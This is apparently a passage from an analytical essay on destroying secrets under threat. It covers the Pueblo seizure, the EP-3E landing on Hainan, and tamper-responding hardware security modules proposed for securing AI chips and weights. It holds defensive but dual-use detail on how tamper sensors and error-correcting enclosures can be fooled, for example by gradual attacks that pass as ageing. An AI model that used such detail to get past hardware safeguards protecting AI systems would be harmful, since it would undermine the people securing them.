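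Bucher could not judge how long the destruction would take, because the Navy had decided that he had no need to know what was in the research space, where the intelligence detachment worked. He indicated at the inquiry that he had never grasped how much there was to destroy. Lieutenant Stephen Harris, who led the detachment, was responsible for that material but spent the crisis supervising radio messages to Japan. "I didn't pay any attention to the emergency destruction," he admitted, according to a damage estimate quoted in Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025). Bucher was assured that the work was going well.

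The crew's tools were too slow for the job. The incinerator burned about 25 pounds of material an hour, so it could have consumed about 27 pounds in the 65 minutes between the order and the boarding. The two shredders managed two reams of paper an hour. Bucher had asked for a rapid-destruction system, but the Navy rejected it as too expensive, and he then bought the incinerator with $1,300 from the crew's recreation fund. According to Time's *The Pueblo*, destroying all the secret material and equipment would have taken several hours. If so, the crew would have had to start before the submarine chaser appeared to finish by those means.

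Throwing material overboard in weighted bags was much faster, but Navy regulations prohibited it because the water was too shallow (the EP-3E's crew in 2001 also had a rule that depended on water depth). Such a rule makes sense when the crew can burn the papers instead. It makes much less sense when the papers would otherwise be left in a passageway for a boarding party, because even in shallow water an adversary has to find and raise the bags. By the time Bucher's crew faced that choice, men who tried to throw things out of portholes were drawing fire.

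According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the crew had about 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher machines, although more than two and a half hours passed between first contact and boarding. Estimates for the whole destruction effort are similar, at 20 to 40 minutes. If these figures and the chronology are right, the crew lost at least 20 of the 65 minutes after Bucher's order, probably to confusion and to men moving into position. The ship carried ten cipher machines, and the crew spent 15 to 20 minutes on just one of them and its rotors (the wired wheels that scramble the text). More men would not have helped much, because the cipher room was already too crowded to swing a sledgehammer properly.

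The last machine the crew reached was one of two KW-7s, which encrypted teletype messages. They turned to it only after the North Koreans had boarded, and by then could not find a sledgehammer, axe or chipping hammer. They probably left it until last because Pueblo was still using it to call for help. Bucher had heard before sailing that he would be on his own if attacked, but during the attack a US Navy station in Japan led him to believe that aircraft might be coming. That gave him a reason to stall and to keep the ship's communications working. The aircraft carrier Enterprise, about 550 nautical miles from Wonsan, received word of the crisis at 14:30, two minutes before the boarding.

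Until 13:27 the crew could have destroyed classified material without being shot at. After that, Bucher could gain time only by stalling the North Koreans, which put the crew at risk. His first stop ended the shelling. His second, about half an hour later, drew fire that killed Fireman Duane Hodges, who was helping to destroy classified material, and seriously wounded three other men. Bucher's own account is that he had turned back out to sea to gain time. Either way, he was trying to make up for destruction that could have begun before the shooting, and he later wrote that he wondered whether the few minutes gained had been worth it.

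### The inquiry and Bucher's defence

Five admirals under Vice Admiral Harold Bowen opened a court of inquiry in January 1969. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that they adjourned on 13 March and issued their findings on 5 May, recommending that the Navy court-martial both Bucher and Harris. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Bucher Trial Quashed*, two of the five charges against Bucher alleged that he had negligently failed to destroy all the classified material and to ensure that his crew had the skills to do it. None of the five concerned when he gave the order to destroy it.

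The court's opinion on timing was, if anything, favourable to him. It held that the crew could have destroyed all the classified documents in the time available if properly organised men below decks had filled the weighted bags and thrown them overboard, at minimal risk of exposure. On that view, 13:27 was early enough for the documents, and the fault lay in preparation. However, the opinion covered documents but not machines, and it relied on a method that the regulations ruled out at that depth. It also assumed an organised crew, although the court found that the ship lacked the facilities, organisation and procedures for rapid destruction. The opinion therefore supports only a weaker claim, that an hour would probably have been enough for a trained crew with the bags already packed.

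In endorsing the findings, Admiral John Hyland, commander of the Pacific Fleet, used words such as "incredible, shocking, and unforgivable" to describe Bucher's decision not to fight. He regarded the loss of secret material as the real tragedy of the incident, yet he recommended letters of reprimand instead of trials. The Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Thomas Moorer, also declined to support the trials. The admirals on the court had voted 3–2 for courts-martial before the two dissenters went along with the majority.

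On 6 May the Secretary of the Navy, John Chafee, announced that he would take no disciplinary action against anyone. He said of Bucher and Harris that "they have suffered enough", and that the consequences "must in fairness be borne by all". He made clear that he was not ruling on whether the officers were guilty. His decision also ended the cases against Johnson and Captain Everett Gladding, who had directed the Naval Security Group in the Pacific. The court had blamed Gladding for failing to make sure that Pueblo and its detachment were ready. No trial ever decided whether Bucher should have ordered destruction sooner.

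Bucher's defence is strongest on the means of destruction. His superiors had refused his request for faster equipment, and nobody had properly warned him of the danger. His defence is weaker on general quarters. He argued that sounding the alarm could have provoked North Korea, which he had orders not to do. That is a good reason to keep men away from the guns, but it does not explain why the men with destruction duties could not have gone quietly to their places below decks, out of the North Koreans' sight. An NSA report also faulted him for not ensuring that his men knew what to do in an emergency, which he could have done without new equipment.

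### Whether he should have ordered it at first contact

If Bucher had followed a rule of destroying everything at the first close approach, he would have disabled Pueblo on 20 January, when the submarine chaser passed. Even if he had adopted the rule only on 23 January, he would have lost four more days of planned collection off North Korea, the receivers and the secure link with Japan. Nothing he knew at 11:50 justified those losses. Visible destruction might also have given the ship away. NSA intercepted North Korean radio messages reporting that Pueblo's crew were burning material and throwing things overboard, and a ship that claimed to be doing hydrographic research would have struggled to explain this at noon.

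Bucher's evidence did become strong enough before the shooting started, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose he put the chance of a seizure at 1 percent when the submarine chaser appeared. Suppose also that a signalled threat to open fire is five times as common in seizures as in harassment, and an armed boarding party thirty times as common. The chance of a seizure would then be about 5 percent after the threat at 12:27 and about 60 percent when the boarding party appeared at 13:00. If he had known of the Blue House raid and therefore started from 5 percent, the figures would be about 21 and 89 percent. In this example, the missing intelligence would have roughly quadrupled his estimate at 12:27.

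With a separate threshold for each kind of material, Bucher could have destroyed some of it at noon with almost no loss, because the ship had no further use for it on that voyage. This included intelligence messages the crew had already read, keys for March, which the ship would not need because it was due back in port on 4 February, and four KG-14 cipher machines for which Pueblo carried no keys. Destroying those machines would have cost the Navy only their price. He could have destroyed the manuals and the remaining reserve keys at about 13:00, when the armed party appeared. He had to leave the cipher machine that carried the calls for help until last.

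Starting at 13:00 instead of 13:27 would have given the crew 92 minutes for destruction instead of 65, with the first 27 free of gunfire. At their actual pace, that was enough time to destroy one or two more cipher machines, or to throw the broken parts overboard instead of leaving them on the deck. They still could not have destroyed everything. Even if the order had come at 11:50, the incinerator could have burned only about 68 pounds.

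The crew had a much better chance to destroy material the day before. When the trawlers left on the afternoon of 22 January, Bucher knew that North Korea had looked closely at his ship, and he had most of a day without interference. In twenty hours the crew could have burned about 500 pounds of paper, working at an ordinary pace with the ventilation open. If the alarm had proved false, the ship would have lost only documents it did not need.

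The crew could have destroyed the keys whose loss did the most damage without judging the threat, because a Navy directive required each custodian to destroy keys by the 15th of the month after they went out of use. Headquarters normally sent a list authorising the destruction, and the post office returned Pueblo's list undelivered, but the directive required the custodian to destroy the keys by that date even if no list arrived. NSA judged that if these old keys had not been lost, the danger to US messages would have been negligible, except for messages with copies left on the ship. The November keys were due for destruction by 15 December, while Pueblo was in port in Japan, and the December keys by 15 January, eight days before the submarine chaser appeared.

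## The EP-3E at Hainan, 2001: a destruction rule that depended on where the aircraft came down

Unlike Bucher, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, the EP-3E's 26-year-old commander, did not have to decide whether the threat was real, because everyone aboard knew after the collision that the aircraft might not stay in the air. They did not know whether it would come down in the sea or on a runway, and their squadron's written rule for emergency destruction depended on which. Osborn changed his plan twice, and some of the crew still expected to come down in the sea when they heard the landing gear deploy.

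### Twenty-nine minutes from collision to runway

The U.S. Navy and NSA reconstructed the sequence of events from mission records and interviews with the whole crew. Their times are in UTC, eight hours behind Hainan, so the collision happened at 9:05 a.m. local time.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 00:55 | The crew sees two Chinese fighters and turns for home early. | −10 |
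| 01:02 to 01:04 | One fighter approaches to within ten feet, falls back, approaches to within five feet, and falls back again. | −3 to −1 |
| 01:05 | On its third approach the fighter hits the EP-3E's left outboard propeller and breaks in half. The EP-3E rolls nearly upside down and dives. | 0 |
| 01:05 to about 01:13 | Osborn orders the crew to prepare to bail out. With partial control restored, he orders them to prepare to ditch and to begin emergency destruction. | 0 to 8 |
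| 01:13 | The crew sends a MAYDAY call over a secure satellite radio. | 8 |
| Not recorded | With the aircraft holding 8,000 feet, Osborn decides to land at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan. | |
| 01:34 | The EP-3E lands. | 29 |
| 01:41 | The crew reports that it is on the ground. | 36 |
| About 02:00 | Osborn orders the crew off the aircraft. | 55 |

The Intercept's *Burn After Reading* puts the time between collision and landing at about 40 minutes, over a third longer than the official 29 minutes. In an interview reprinted in Station HYPO's *Lt. Shane Osborn* (2025), Osborn recalled that it took half an hour to reach Hainan, which agrees with the official figure.

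Accounts also differ on how far from the island the collision happened. The official figure is 70 nautical miles, but a diplomat's recollection in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) puts it at about 110. At the 240 knots the crew reported in its MAYDAY call, flying 110 nautical miles would have taken nearly all of the 29 minutes, leaving no time for the dive or for Osborn's low pass over the airfield before landing. The official figure fits the timing much better.

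Nothing before 01:05 was a reasonable trigger for destruction. In the preceding months Chinese fighters had frequently come within 100 feet of US reconnaissance aircraft, four times within 50 feet and once within ten. The United States protested to Beijing in December 2000, but neither Pacific Command nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the crews new instructions for such encounters.

### Bail out, ditch or land

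While the aircraft was still diving, Osborn ordered the crew to prepare to bail out. It fell about 14,000 feet before he regained full control. He later said he had thought some of the crew might survive by parachute, but certainly not all.

Osborn thought ditching was worse. The aircraft had no working flaps (the wing surfaces that let it fly slowly enough to land), some of its instruments had failed, and with so much fuel left it was 30,000 pounds too heavy for a normal landing. He told The Intercept that putting it in the water "would have killed us all". The U.S. Navy and NSA wrote, a little more cautiously, that the damaged aircraft was unlikely to survive a ditching and that the crew's chances in a bail-out were uncertain.

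Landing was also dangerous because Osborn had to touch down far above the usual speed and did not know until the final approach whether he had a nose wheel. Nobody at Lingshui answered his distress calls. According to Osborn, the second Chinese pilot asked for permission to shoot the EP-3E down once it entered Chinese airspace, and did not get it.

Critics inside and outside the military argued for years that Osborn should not have taken the aircraft to China. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told the Omaha World-Herald that Osborn "should have ditched it at sea, or taken it anyplace but China". Van Tol later told The Intercept that he hesitated to question a pilot who had been on the scene, but still thought that Osborn had a duty to protect the aircraft's secrets better and that Vietnam might have been an option.

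Vietnam was about 180 miles from the collision and Hainan about 70, so at 240 knots the flight to Vietnam would have taken about 25 minutes longer. The best argument for going there is that the crew would have had nearly twice as long to empty the aircraft, and any secrets left aboard would not have gone straight to China. But Osborn did not know how long the aircraft would hold together. When Lockheed Martin's technicians later took it apart, they removed a length of broken antenna wire that had wrapped around the tail, and the left elevator, which helps control pitch, fell to the ground because only the wire had been holding it on. Osborn could not have known that in the air, but he did know that he had lost an engine and could barely control the aircraft, which also favoured landing at the nearest runway.

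The case for ditching is weaker still. Ditching to protect secrets would have been a form of emergency destruction, and it would probably have killed the 24 people aboard. In the threshold formula, the harm H would have exceeded the loss L, so even certain capture could not have justified it. Ditching was also unnecessary, because the crew could throw most of the secret material into the sea through a hatch.

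StrategyPage's *China* (2001) claims, without naming a source, that until a few years earlier EP-3 crews off China had orders to ditch even at the risk of their lives. If such orders existed, they were no longer in force in 2001. The U.S. Navy and NSA found no written guidance on which countries a damaged aircraft could land in, or on whether the crew should destroy the aircraft. They credited Osborn and the flight crew with "superb airmanship and teamwork" that saved 24 people and an $80 million aircraft. Osborn received the Distinguished Flying Cross. A separate Navy investigation, described in CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, found no fault with the crew, and in March 2003 the vice chief of naval operations, Admiral William Fallon, recommended no disciplinary action.

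### The 6,000-foot rule

The rule was part of the emergency action plan of Osborn's squadron, Fleet Air Reconnaissance Squadron One. As the U.S. Navy and NSA summarise it, the crew had to carry out emergency destruction if the aircraft was going to land in hostile territory or ditch in less than 6,000 feet of water. In deeper water, the crew should let all classified material go down with the aircraft. The mission commander made the final decision, and the plan put the crew's safety before destruction.

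The deep-water exception is sensible because salvage is hard at that depth and a crew about to hit the sea has more urgent things to do than smash computers. Even throwing things out was dangerous on the EP-3E, where three people had to hold the man at the open hatch so that the airflow did not pull him out.

But the exception for deep water made destruction depend on a prediction of where the aircraft would come down, which can change within minutes. Water generally gets shallower towards a coast, so as an aircraft flies towards land, "prepare to ditch" can mean leaving the material aboard at one moment and destroying it ten minutes later. Most of the crew had no way to know the depth of the water, and many could not hear the cockpit.

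For material that the crew could carry to the hatch, the forecast hardly mattered.

| Where the aircraft comes down | What the plan required | What throwing out papers and laptops would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile territory | Destroy | Nothing, since the adversary would take them anyway |
| Sea less than 6,000 feet deep | Destroy | Nothing, since they would sink anyway |
| Deeper sea | Leave aboard | Nothing, apart from the effort and the danger at the hatch |
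| Friendly airfield | No emergency destruction | Copies that the squadron could replace |

Once the aircraft could no longer reach a friendly airfield, K, the loss from a false alarm, was therefore close to zero for this material, and so was the threshold probability of capture. The crew could have used a simpler rule, which was to throw out everything portable not needed to fly or communicate once no friendly airfield was in reach. That rule would have applied within minutes of the collision, and no later change of plan would have cancelled it.

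Osborn ordered destruction before the plan required it. According to the U.S. Navy and NSA, he gave the order when he told the crew to prepare to ditch. The Navy investigation that CBS News describes concluded that the procedures did not call for destruction then, or while the crew was still regaining control. That is consistent with a ditching in deep water.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* dates the start of destruction later, to Osborn's decision to land on Hainan. So does a crew member who told The Intercept that about 20 minutes remained by then. The U.S. Navy and NSA's version is probably more reliable, because their investigators interviewed all 24 people aboard, and many of the crew did not learn of the decision to land until the end. In either version, the crew had roughly 20 minutes in the air, minus the time they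 spent strapped in for the landing.

### How the crew kept preparing for the wrong ending

The U.S. Navy and NSA traced the failure to a series of missed messages. When Osborn gave the bail-out order over the loudspeakers, the crew took off their headsets to put on parachutes, survival vests and helmets. Spoken orders were unreliable from then on, because the headsets were off, the helmets fitted tightly, and the damaged aircraft was so noisy that people could hardly understand each other when shouting at close range.

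Many of the crew did not hear the next order, to prepare to ditch and begin destruction, and started only because they saw others doing it. Nobody behind the navigator's station plugged a helmet into the intercom, because the cords would have kept them at their seats. The cockpit crew, the radar specialists and the communications specialists worked as three separate groups and did not coordinate. Some off-duty members of the flight crew went straight to their ditching positions in the galley and took little part in the destruction.

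The senior evaluator, the officer who was supposed to link the cockpit with the cabin in an emergency, hit the laptops with the aircraft's fire axe himself and then threw material out of the hatch. While he did so, he could not see what the other groups were doing. He decided there was no time to fetch the squadron's emergency plan, which was aboard with a checklist for each crew member.

Osborn did not announce over the loudspeakers that he had decided to land. The cockpit crew discussed it on the intercom, which hardly anyone in the cabin was connected to. Osborn told the senior evaluator in person, but the evaluator did not tell the rest of the crew.

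The officer in charge of the communications specialists therefore still expected to ditch, and chose not to throw their material out of the aircraft. The specialists had packed papers into locking satchels to jettison them, but then put the satchels in a cabinet and stowed an undamaged laptop in the galley. Leaving the material aboard was reasonable for an aircraft expected to sink in deep water, whether or not anyone had the 6,000-foot rule in mind. Several people who watched the packing thought the satchels should be thrown out of the hatch, but none of them told the officer.

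As the aircraft neared land, Osborn told everyone to strap in, which ended the destruction work. Many of the crew did not realise they were landing until they saw land through a window or heard the landing gear.

The crew had a second chance to destroy material during the roughly 26 minutes between touchdown and their departure, because the Chinese soldiers stayed outside throughout. They could no longer drop anything into the sea, but they could have searched the cabinets and galley and attacked the untouched laptop. Instead they tore up loose papers and tapes and scattered the pieces. The officer in charge of the communications specialists did not tell Osborn or the senior evaluator that all of the group's material was still aboard. Neither asked, and nobody searched the aircraft. Osborn left believing that only scraps and wrecked equipment remained.

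A report back to the commander would have exposed the mistake. On the US Army's RC-7, a smaller aircraft that did similar work, each operator completed a checklist and told the mission supervisor, who told the cockpit. The EP-3E's crew gave no such reports, so Osborn had no evidence that anyone had carried out an order to destroy.

### What the crew destroyed too soon

In the same half hour the crew also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists, because people in the cockpit were passing documents back for destruction without sorting them. The pilots then had no written emergency procedures as they flew a crippled aircraft towards a landing without flaps.

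The communications operator repeatedly tried to send "GOING DOWN" over a secure satellite link, but nobody received it. The attempts ended when the crew destroyed the secure communications equipment. Somebody also cut the power to another satellite radio, which had carried the MAYDAY call, and this erased the frequencies stored in its memory. The crew had already destroyed the paper copies, so contact after landing depended on what the senior evaluator could remember.

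The crew also destroyed things in the wrong order. Keys and codebooks were among the most important items to destroy, and the navigator had put most of them in a locked metal box, ready to throw out of the hatch. Someone took the box from her and battered equipment with it until it sprang open and scattered the keys, and the crew lost time picking them up. But the operators put most of their effort into the screens and control panels in front of them, which were easy to reach and break, and the more important components behind the panels survived.

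These errors need different remedies. The crew could have prevented the damage from the metal box by ranking items in advance. For the checklists and radios, the crew needed a list of things to keep until the end. The U.S. Navy and NSA recommended that emergency procedures name the communications equipment that a crew should not zeroize or destroy while it is still needed.

Once the crew had restored radio contact on the ground, it could have asked headquarters for instructions, and an officer there might have asked whether the destruction of secret material was complete. Osborn did not ask for guidance. He judged that the soldiers outside were growing impatient and shut the aircraft down before staff could bring senior officers at Pacific Command to the radio.

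### Time or training

The U.S. Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had "sufficient time to jettison all sensitive materials". According to the separate Navy investigation reported by CBS News, however, the crew destroyed material while "probably still in shock" and with "very little time prior to landing".

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because throwing papers or equipment out of a hatch takes far less time than destroying them on board. Destroying a computer inside the aircraft was slow and unreliable. The EP-3E had no shredder, and its fire axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. When investigators later dropped and stamped on similar computers at a test centre, they never did enough damage to rule out recovering the data. Erasing the disks with software was no quicker, and took about three hours on the Air Force's larger RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft.

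The finding of "sufficient time" is therefore convincing for papers and portable computers, because the crew had packed satchels and an open hatch and only had to carry the satchels to it. The finding does not apply to the equipment built into the aircraft, which the crew could not throw out and had no proper tools to destroy.

Throwing material out was also risky. The diplomat quoted by ADST had heard that some papers apparently went out over land, where the Chinese may have recovered them. The U.S. Navy and NSA judged recovery very unlikely because the crew had scattered small objects over a wide stretch of sea, and they found no evidence that anyone had watched the objects fall. A few stray pages would have been a smaller loss than the satchels left in the cabinet.

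The U.S. Navy and NSA called the lack of training the primary cause of the compromise. Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an emergency destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had been taught the procedures but had never practised them, and eight had had no training at all. The squadron's plan required at least one drill during each deployment, but this crew had held none. About half the problem came from how the Navy assembled the crew. The squadron's people trained in the United States and the communications specialists trained in Japan under another command, so a full crew often met for the first time on its first mission.

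The crew had practised preparing to bail out many times, and they largely succeeded at it in the worst minutes of the emergency. A few minutes later, in the same noise, they did badly at destruction. Training probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Destruction required people in different parts of the aircraft to know what the others were doing and where the aircraft was going, whereas one person can put on a parachute with no information beyond the order.

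Some of the loss would probably have happened even with good drills, because the tools were poor and the aircraft carried classified material that the mission did not need. But the loss of the satchels and the undamaged laptop can be traced to one missing announcement, that the aircraft was going to land in China. If Osborn or the senior evaluator had made sure the whole cabin understood this, even an untrained crew would have had an obvious reason to open the cabinet. Drills that change the scenario halfway through would have taught the crew to pass on such news. The U.S. Navy and NSA recommended such drills, with time limits and with the crew preparing to bail out or ditch at the same time.

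Other units had procedures that relied less on a forecast. RC-135 crews worked in two phases. They first destroyed whatever the mission did not need and tore paper into pieces ready to throw out. In the second phase, they erased disks, zeroized cipher equipment and jettisoned the paper. Only the second phase required a firm decision. These crews did not practise in flight either, so nobody knew how well the plan would work in a badly damaged aircraft.

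### Replacing what the crew left behind

The crew threw out an estimated 95 percent of its keys and codebooks and tore up the remaining paper by hand before leaving. US experts later showed that they could piece together key tape torn this way, and evidence from the recovered aircraft showed that China had kept some of the fragments. The US Navy and NSA therefore treated everything left aboard as compromised.

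Work to replace the aircraft's cryptographic keys began the same day. NSA staff asked colleagues in Okinawa, where the flight had started, which keys it carried, and then told the authorities that controlled those keys to replace them. Some new keys were already in the region and others went out by radio. The work took less than 15 hours, although the crew had left no accurate inventory. Some messages from 31 March and 1 April stayed at risk if China had recorded them, but there had been little traffic that weekend, and most of it soon lost its value.

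Replacing the Global Positioning System key worldwide took 11 days by the official count and "nearly two weeks" according to The Intercept. US Space Command had never done this before, and the key's users included foreign partners. The key lets a receiver check that a positioning signal is genuine, so an adversary who held it might have been able to mislead users with false signals. The US Navy and NSA knew of no sign that this had happened.

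The GPS key, which was among those left aboard the EP-3E, stayed exposed for more than 17 times as long as the others, so the loss from a captured key depends on how fast its owner can replace it as well as on what it protects. A crew with time to destroy only a few keys should start with those that take longest to replace. Space Command's remedy was to give users the next editions of the key in advance, which reduces L before any emergency starts, but no such remedy exists for an AI model's weights.

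The crew could also have destroyed its keys much faster with electronic devices that hold many keys and erase them in one step. The squadron owned such devices but left them behind on this flight. The keys aboard were mostly on paper tape and included nearly a month's supply that would not come into use until well after the aircraft was due to land.

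## How a device detects tampering and erases its secrets

Even if the EP-3E had carried the electronic key devices its squadron left behind, someone aboard would still have had to order the erasure. Other equipment erases its keys automatically when a sensor detects a break-in. The usual example is the hardware security module, a sealed computer that stores keys and encrypts data inside its own case, so the keys never have to leave it.

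### From sensor to erasure

Sensors in such a device take readings around the clock. A monitoring circuit compares each reading with a reference reading that the manufacturer took while the device was intact. If the difference exceeds an alarm threshold, the circuit erases the keys.

The simplest sensor is a switch that trips when somebody lifts the lid. A conductive mesh protects more of the case. Its fine wires run back and forth through the walls, and damage to them changes their electrical resistance or capacitance (ability to store charge). A light sensor can detect an opening because the inside of a sealed box is dark. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a proposal for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also list sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltage, temperature and its rate of change. They suggest that several sensors should each be able to trigger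 the response alone, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling one. But ten such sensors produce roughly ten times as many false alarms as one.

The keys usually sit in volatile memory, which is quick to erase and loses its data without power. Amazon's key-management module works this way, according to documentation quoted in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021). The monitoring circuit has its own battery, so unplugging the device does not switch it off. If the battery fails too, nobody can know whether someone opened the case in the meantime, so Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power as tampering, including when the cause is a flat battery.

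Manufacturers publish little about how fast their devices respond, because many rely on keeping the design secret. Among research prototypes, one capacitive enclosure takes 50 milliseconds to measure itself completely. A system that monitors radio reflections takes 250 milliseconds per reading with laboratory equipment and 700 with cheap parts, and it averages ten readings, so a full check could take 2.5 to 7 seconds. Petrie and Aarne estimate that ordinary active sensors respond in closer to a millisecond. Erasing the key adds little time, since a typical key is only 32 bytes.

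Frequent readings create many chances for a false alarm. A device that checks itself every 50 milliseconds takes 1.7 million readings a day. If noise is normally distributed and readings are independent, an alarm threshold 4.9 standard deviations from the reference gives about one false alarm a day, and a threshold of 6.3 gives about one every ten years. Random noise is therefore a small problem. Heat and ageing are a much larger one because they push every reading in the same direction for hours or years.

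### What the certification standards require

FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for devices that handle keys, has four security levels and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The table combines an overview by the information-security company atsec (2019), the changes listed in atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), and the chipmaker AMD's primer *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

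| Level | Physical protection | Abnormal temperature and voltage | Erasing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | No specific duty | An operator may do it by following a procedure |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or coatings that show tampering | No specific duty | The device must indicate when erasure is complete |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, sensors on covers and doors, and resistance to probing through openings | Protection or testing | As level 2, and the device must erase unprotected secrets immediately when it detects tampering |
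| 4 | Sensors covering the whole enclosure | Protection, plus defences against deliberately induced faults | As level 3, and erasure must return the device to its factory state |

Automatic tamper response begins at level 3. Amazon's level 3 module has a hard metal case with a switch under its removable cover. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, at level 4, has a mesh around the electronics and sensors for voltage and temperature. Level 4 devices are rare, and Petrie and Aarne counted only four on sale, from two companies.

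"Protection" in the third column means the device detects temperatures or voltages outside its normal range and shuts down or erases its secrets. "Testing" means a laboratory has checked that the device stays secure under those conditions. The previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, required one or the other only at level 4.

With this kind of protection, weather can trigger erasure. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) cites the security policy of one HP module, which treats any temperature below −20 °C or above 100 °C as tampering. That is sensible in a bank's computer room, but many places have winter nights colder than −20 °C. A level 3 device that passed the test may suit a field vehicle better, because it does not have to erase anything when it gets cold.

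### An enclosure that generates its own key

A battery-backed monitor has to run continuously for the life of the device, including in storage and transit. Some researchers have avoided this by deriving the key from the enclosure itself. They use a physical unclonable function (PUF), an object whose random manufacturing variations give it a fingerprint that nobody, including its maker, can reproduce.

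The enclosure Garb and colleagues studied has two layers of 16 copper tracks each, separated by an insulating film. Wherever two tracks cross, they form a tiny capacitor whose exact value depends on small irregularities in the copper. A circuit inside measures 128 differences between these capacitors and uses them to recover a key that unlocks all the other keys on the device.

The manufacturer chooses a random secret and adds redundancy so that the device can correct errors later. It combines the result with measurements of the enclosure and stores only the combination. Every time the device starts, it measures the enclosure again, removes the measurements from the stored combination, corrects any small errors and recovers the secret.

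While the device is off, the key does not exist anywhere in it. The device computes the key from measurements of its tracks, which are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart. A hole 0.3 millimetres across destroys at least two tracks and changes the measurements, so the device computes a wrong key and its other secrets stay encrypted. This works even if no sensor is powered when the damage happens.

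Once the device is running, the key is in memory and needs active protection again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on an AI hardware workshop, describes a design in which the measuring circuit derives the key at start-up, then monitors the enclosure and deletes the key if the enclosure changes. Monitoring matters because generating the key might take seconds, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, which is too slow to stop some attacks. With both modes the device needs no battery, because it holds a usable key only when it has power to guard it.

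### Why tolerance of heat reduces sensitivity to attack

The enclosure's measurements vary from one reading to the next. Garb and colleagues divide the measuring range into 40 intervals of 500 units each. Ordinary electrical noise has a standard deviation of 129 units, so it seldom moves a value out of its interval. Warming the enclosure from 20 to 60 °C, however, shifted most values by up to 700 units and the worst by 1,500, or three intervals. Without error correction, heat alone would make the device lose its secrets.

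Drilling also shifts the values, so a correction scheme strong enough to undo the effect of heat may also undo some of the damage from a drill. The device would then produce the right key for an attacker. Weaker correction makes the enclosure better at detecting attacks but also more likely to fail in the heat.

Heat and drilling leave different patterns. In these measurements, heat increased the standard deviation of the values by 207 units and drilling by 787, and the drill damage was concentrated in the groups of tracks that the drill hit. One earlier approach corrected only small shifts, into a neighbouring interval. Garb and colleagues instead adapted a wiretap code, which was originally designed to let a legitimate receiver read a message while an eavesdropper with a noisier copy cannot. Here the intact enclosure provides the good copy and the drilled one the noisier copy. In simulation,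 the code recovered a 306-bit secret from an intact enclosure, while an attacker with a drilled one would still lack about 100 bits, too many to guess.

That result depends on how much change the code has to tolerate. The temperature data ran from −20 to 60 °C, but the HP module may operate at up to 100 °C. Larger temperature changes spread the values further and make the effects of heat harder to distinguish from those of drilling.

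Battery-backed sensors have a simpler version of the same problem, because raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms from heat but lets more tampering go undetected. More elaborate statistics are of limited help. Page's running total, which adds up weak evidence over many readings, would also add up the effect of a warm afternoon. To allow for ageing, the device could slowly update its reference as the readings drift, but a sufficiently gradual attack might pass as ageing. Staat and colleagues suggest this kind of updating but say that how attackers could exploit it must be studied first.

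### The Anti-Tamper Radio experiments

Two experiments have measured this conflict. Staat and colleagues placed two antennas inside a metal case, one to send radio signals and one to receive them. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting an object changes the pattern that arrives. Two antennas can monitor an entire server this way, without a mesh around it.

The researchers first tested the method in an empty aluminium box, where it could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. They then tested it in a working server with its fans running, alternating the processor load between zero and full every few hours for ten days. A robot repeatedly lowered a one-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into the case through pre-drilled holes in the lid. To reduce the effect of heat and fans, the researchers recorded 300 readings before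 the test and discarded the 30 percent of radio frequencies that fluctuated most.

With the laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions (97 to 99 percent). With radio chips costing less than five dollars each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions (77 to 92 percent). The results varied over the ten days as the readings drifted.

These rates cover only the part of the server that the antennas monitored well. The needle could enter at 170 positions, but the long test left out some of them, mostly in an area where the radio signal was weak. If the system had missed the needle at all the omitted positions, it would have detected it at only about two thirds of the 170. More antennas would cover more of the case.

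The false-alarm rate over the ten-day test was zero, but only because the researchers set the alarm threshold so that no untampered reading exceeded it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur after the test. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as one every three or four days. The test also left out severe cold, humidity, vibration and mechanical shock, all of which a field vehicle would face.

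In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which a controller can switch between two states. Switching them changes how radio waves travel inside the case. It also makes an untampered signal harder to fake, since the attacker does not know the current setting.

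A robot inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick 20 millimetres deep into a desktop computer at 250 positions. With a band of frequencies 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected every insertion. Such a wide band can interfere with other radio services and break spectrum rules, so the researchers also tried a band of 20 megahertz, 350 times narrower. With this narrower band, the system missed 77 percent of insertions at one frequency.

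The next experiment measured the effect of a fan inside the case, again with the narrow band. The table's results for random settings are averages over 50 reflector arrangements. For the optimised setting, a search program chose the arrangement that kept the signal steadiest while the fan was running, using no data about tampering.

| Reflector setting | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms among untampered readings | Needle insertions missed |
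|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 25% |
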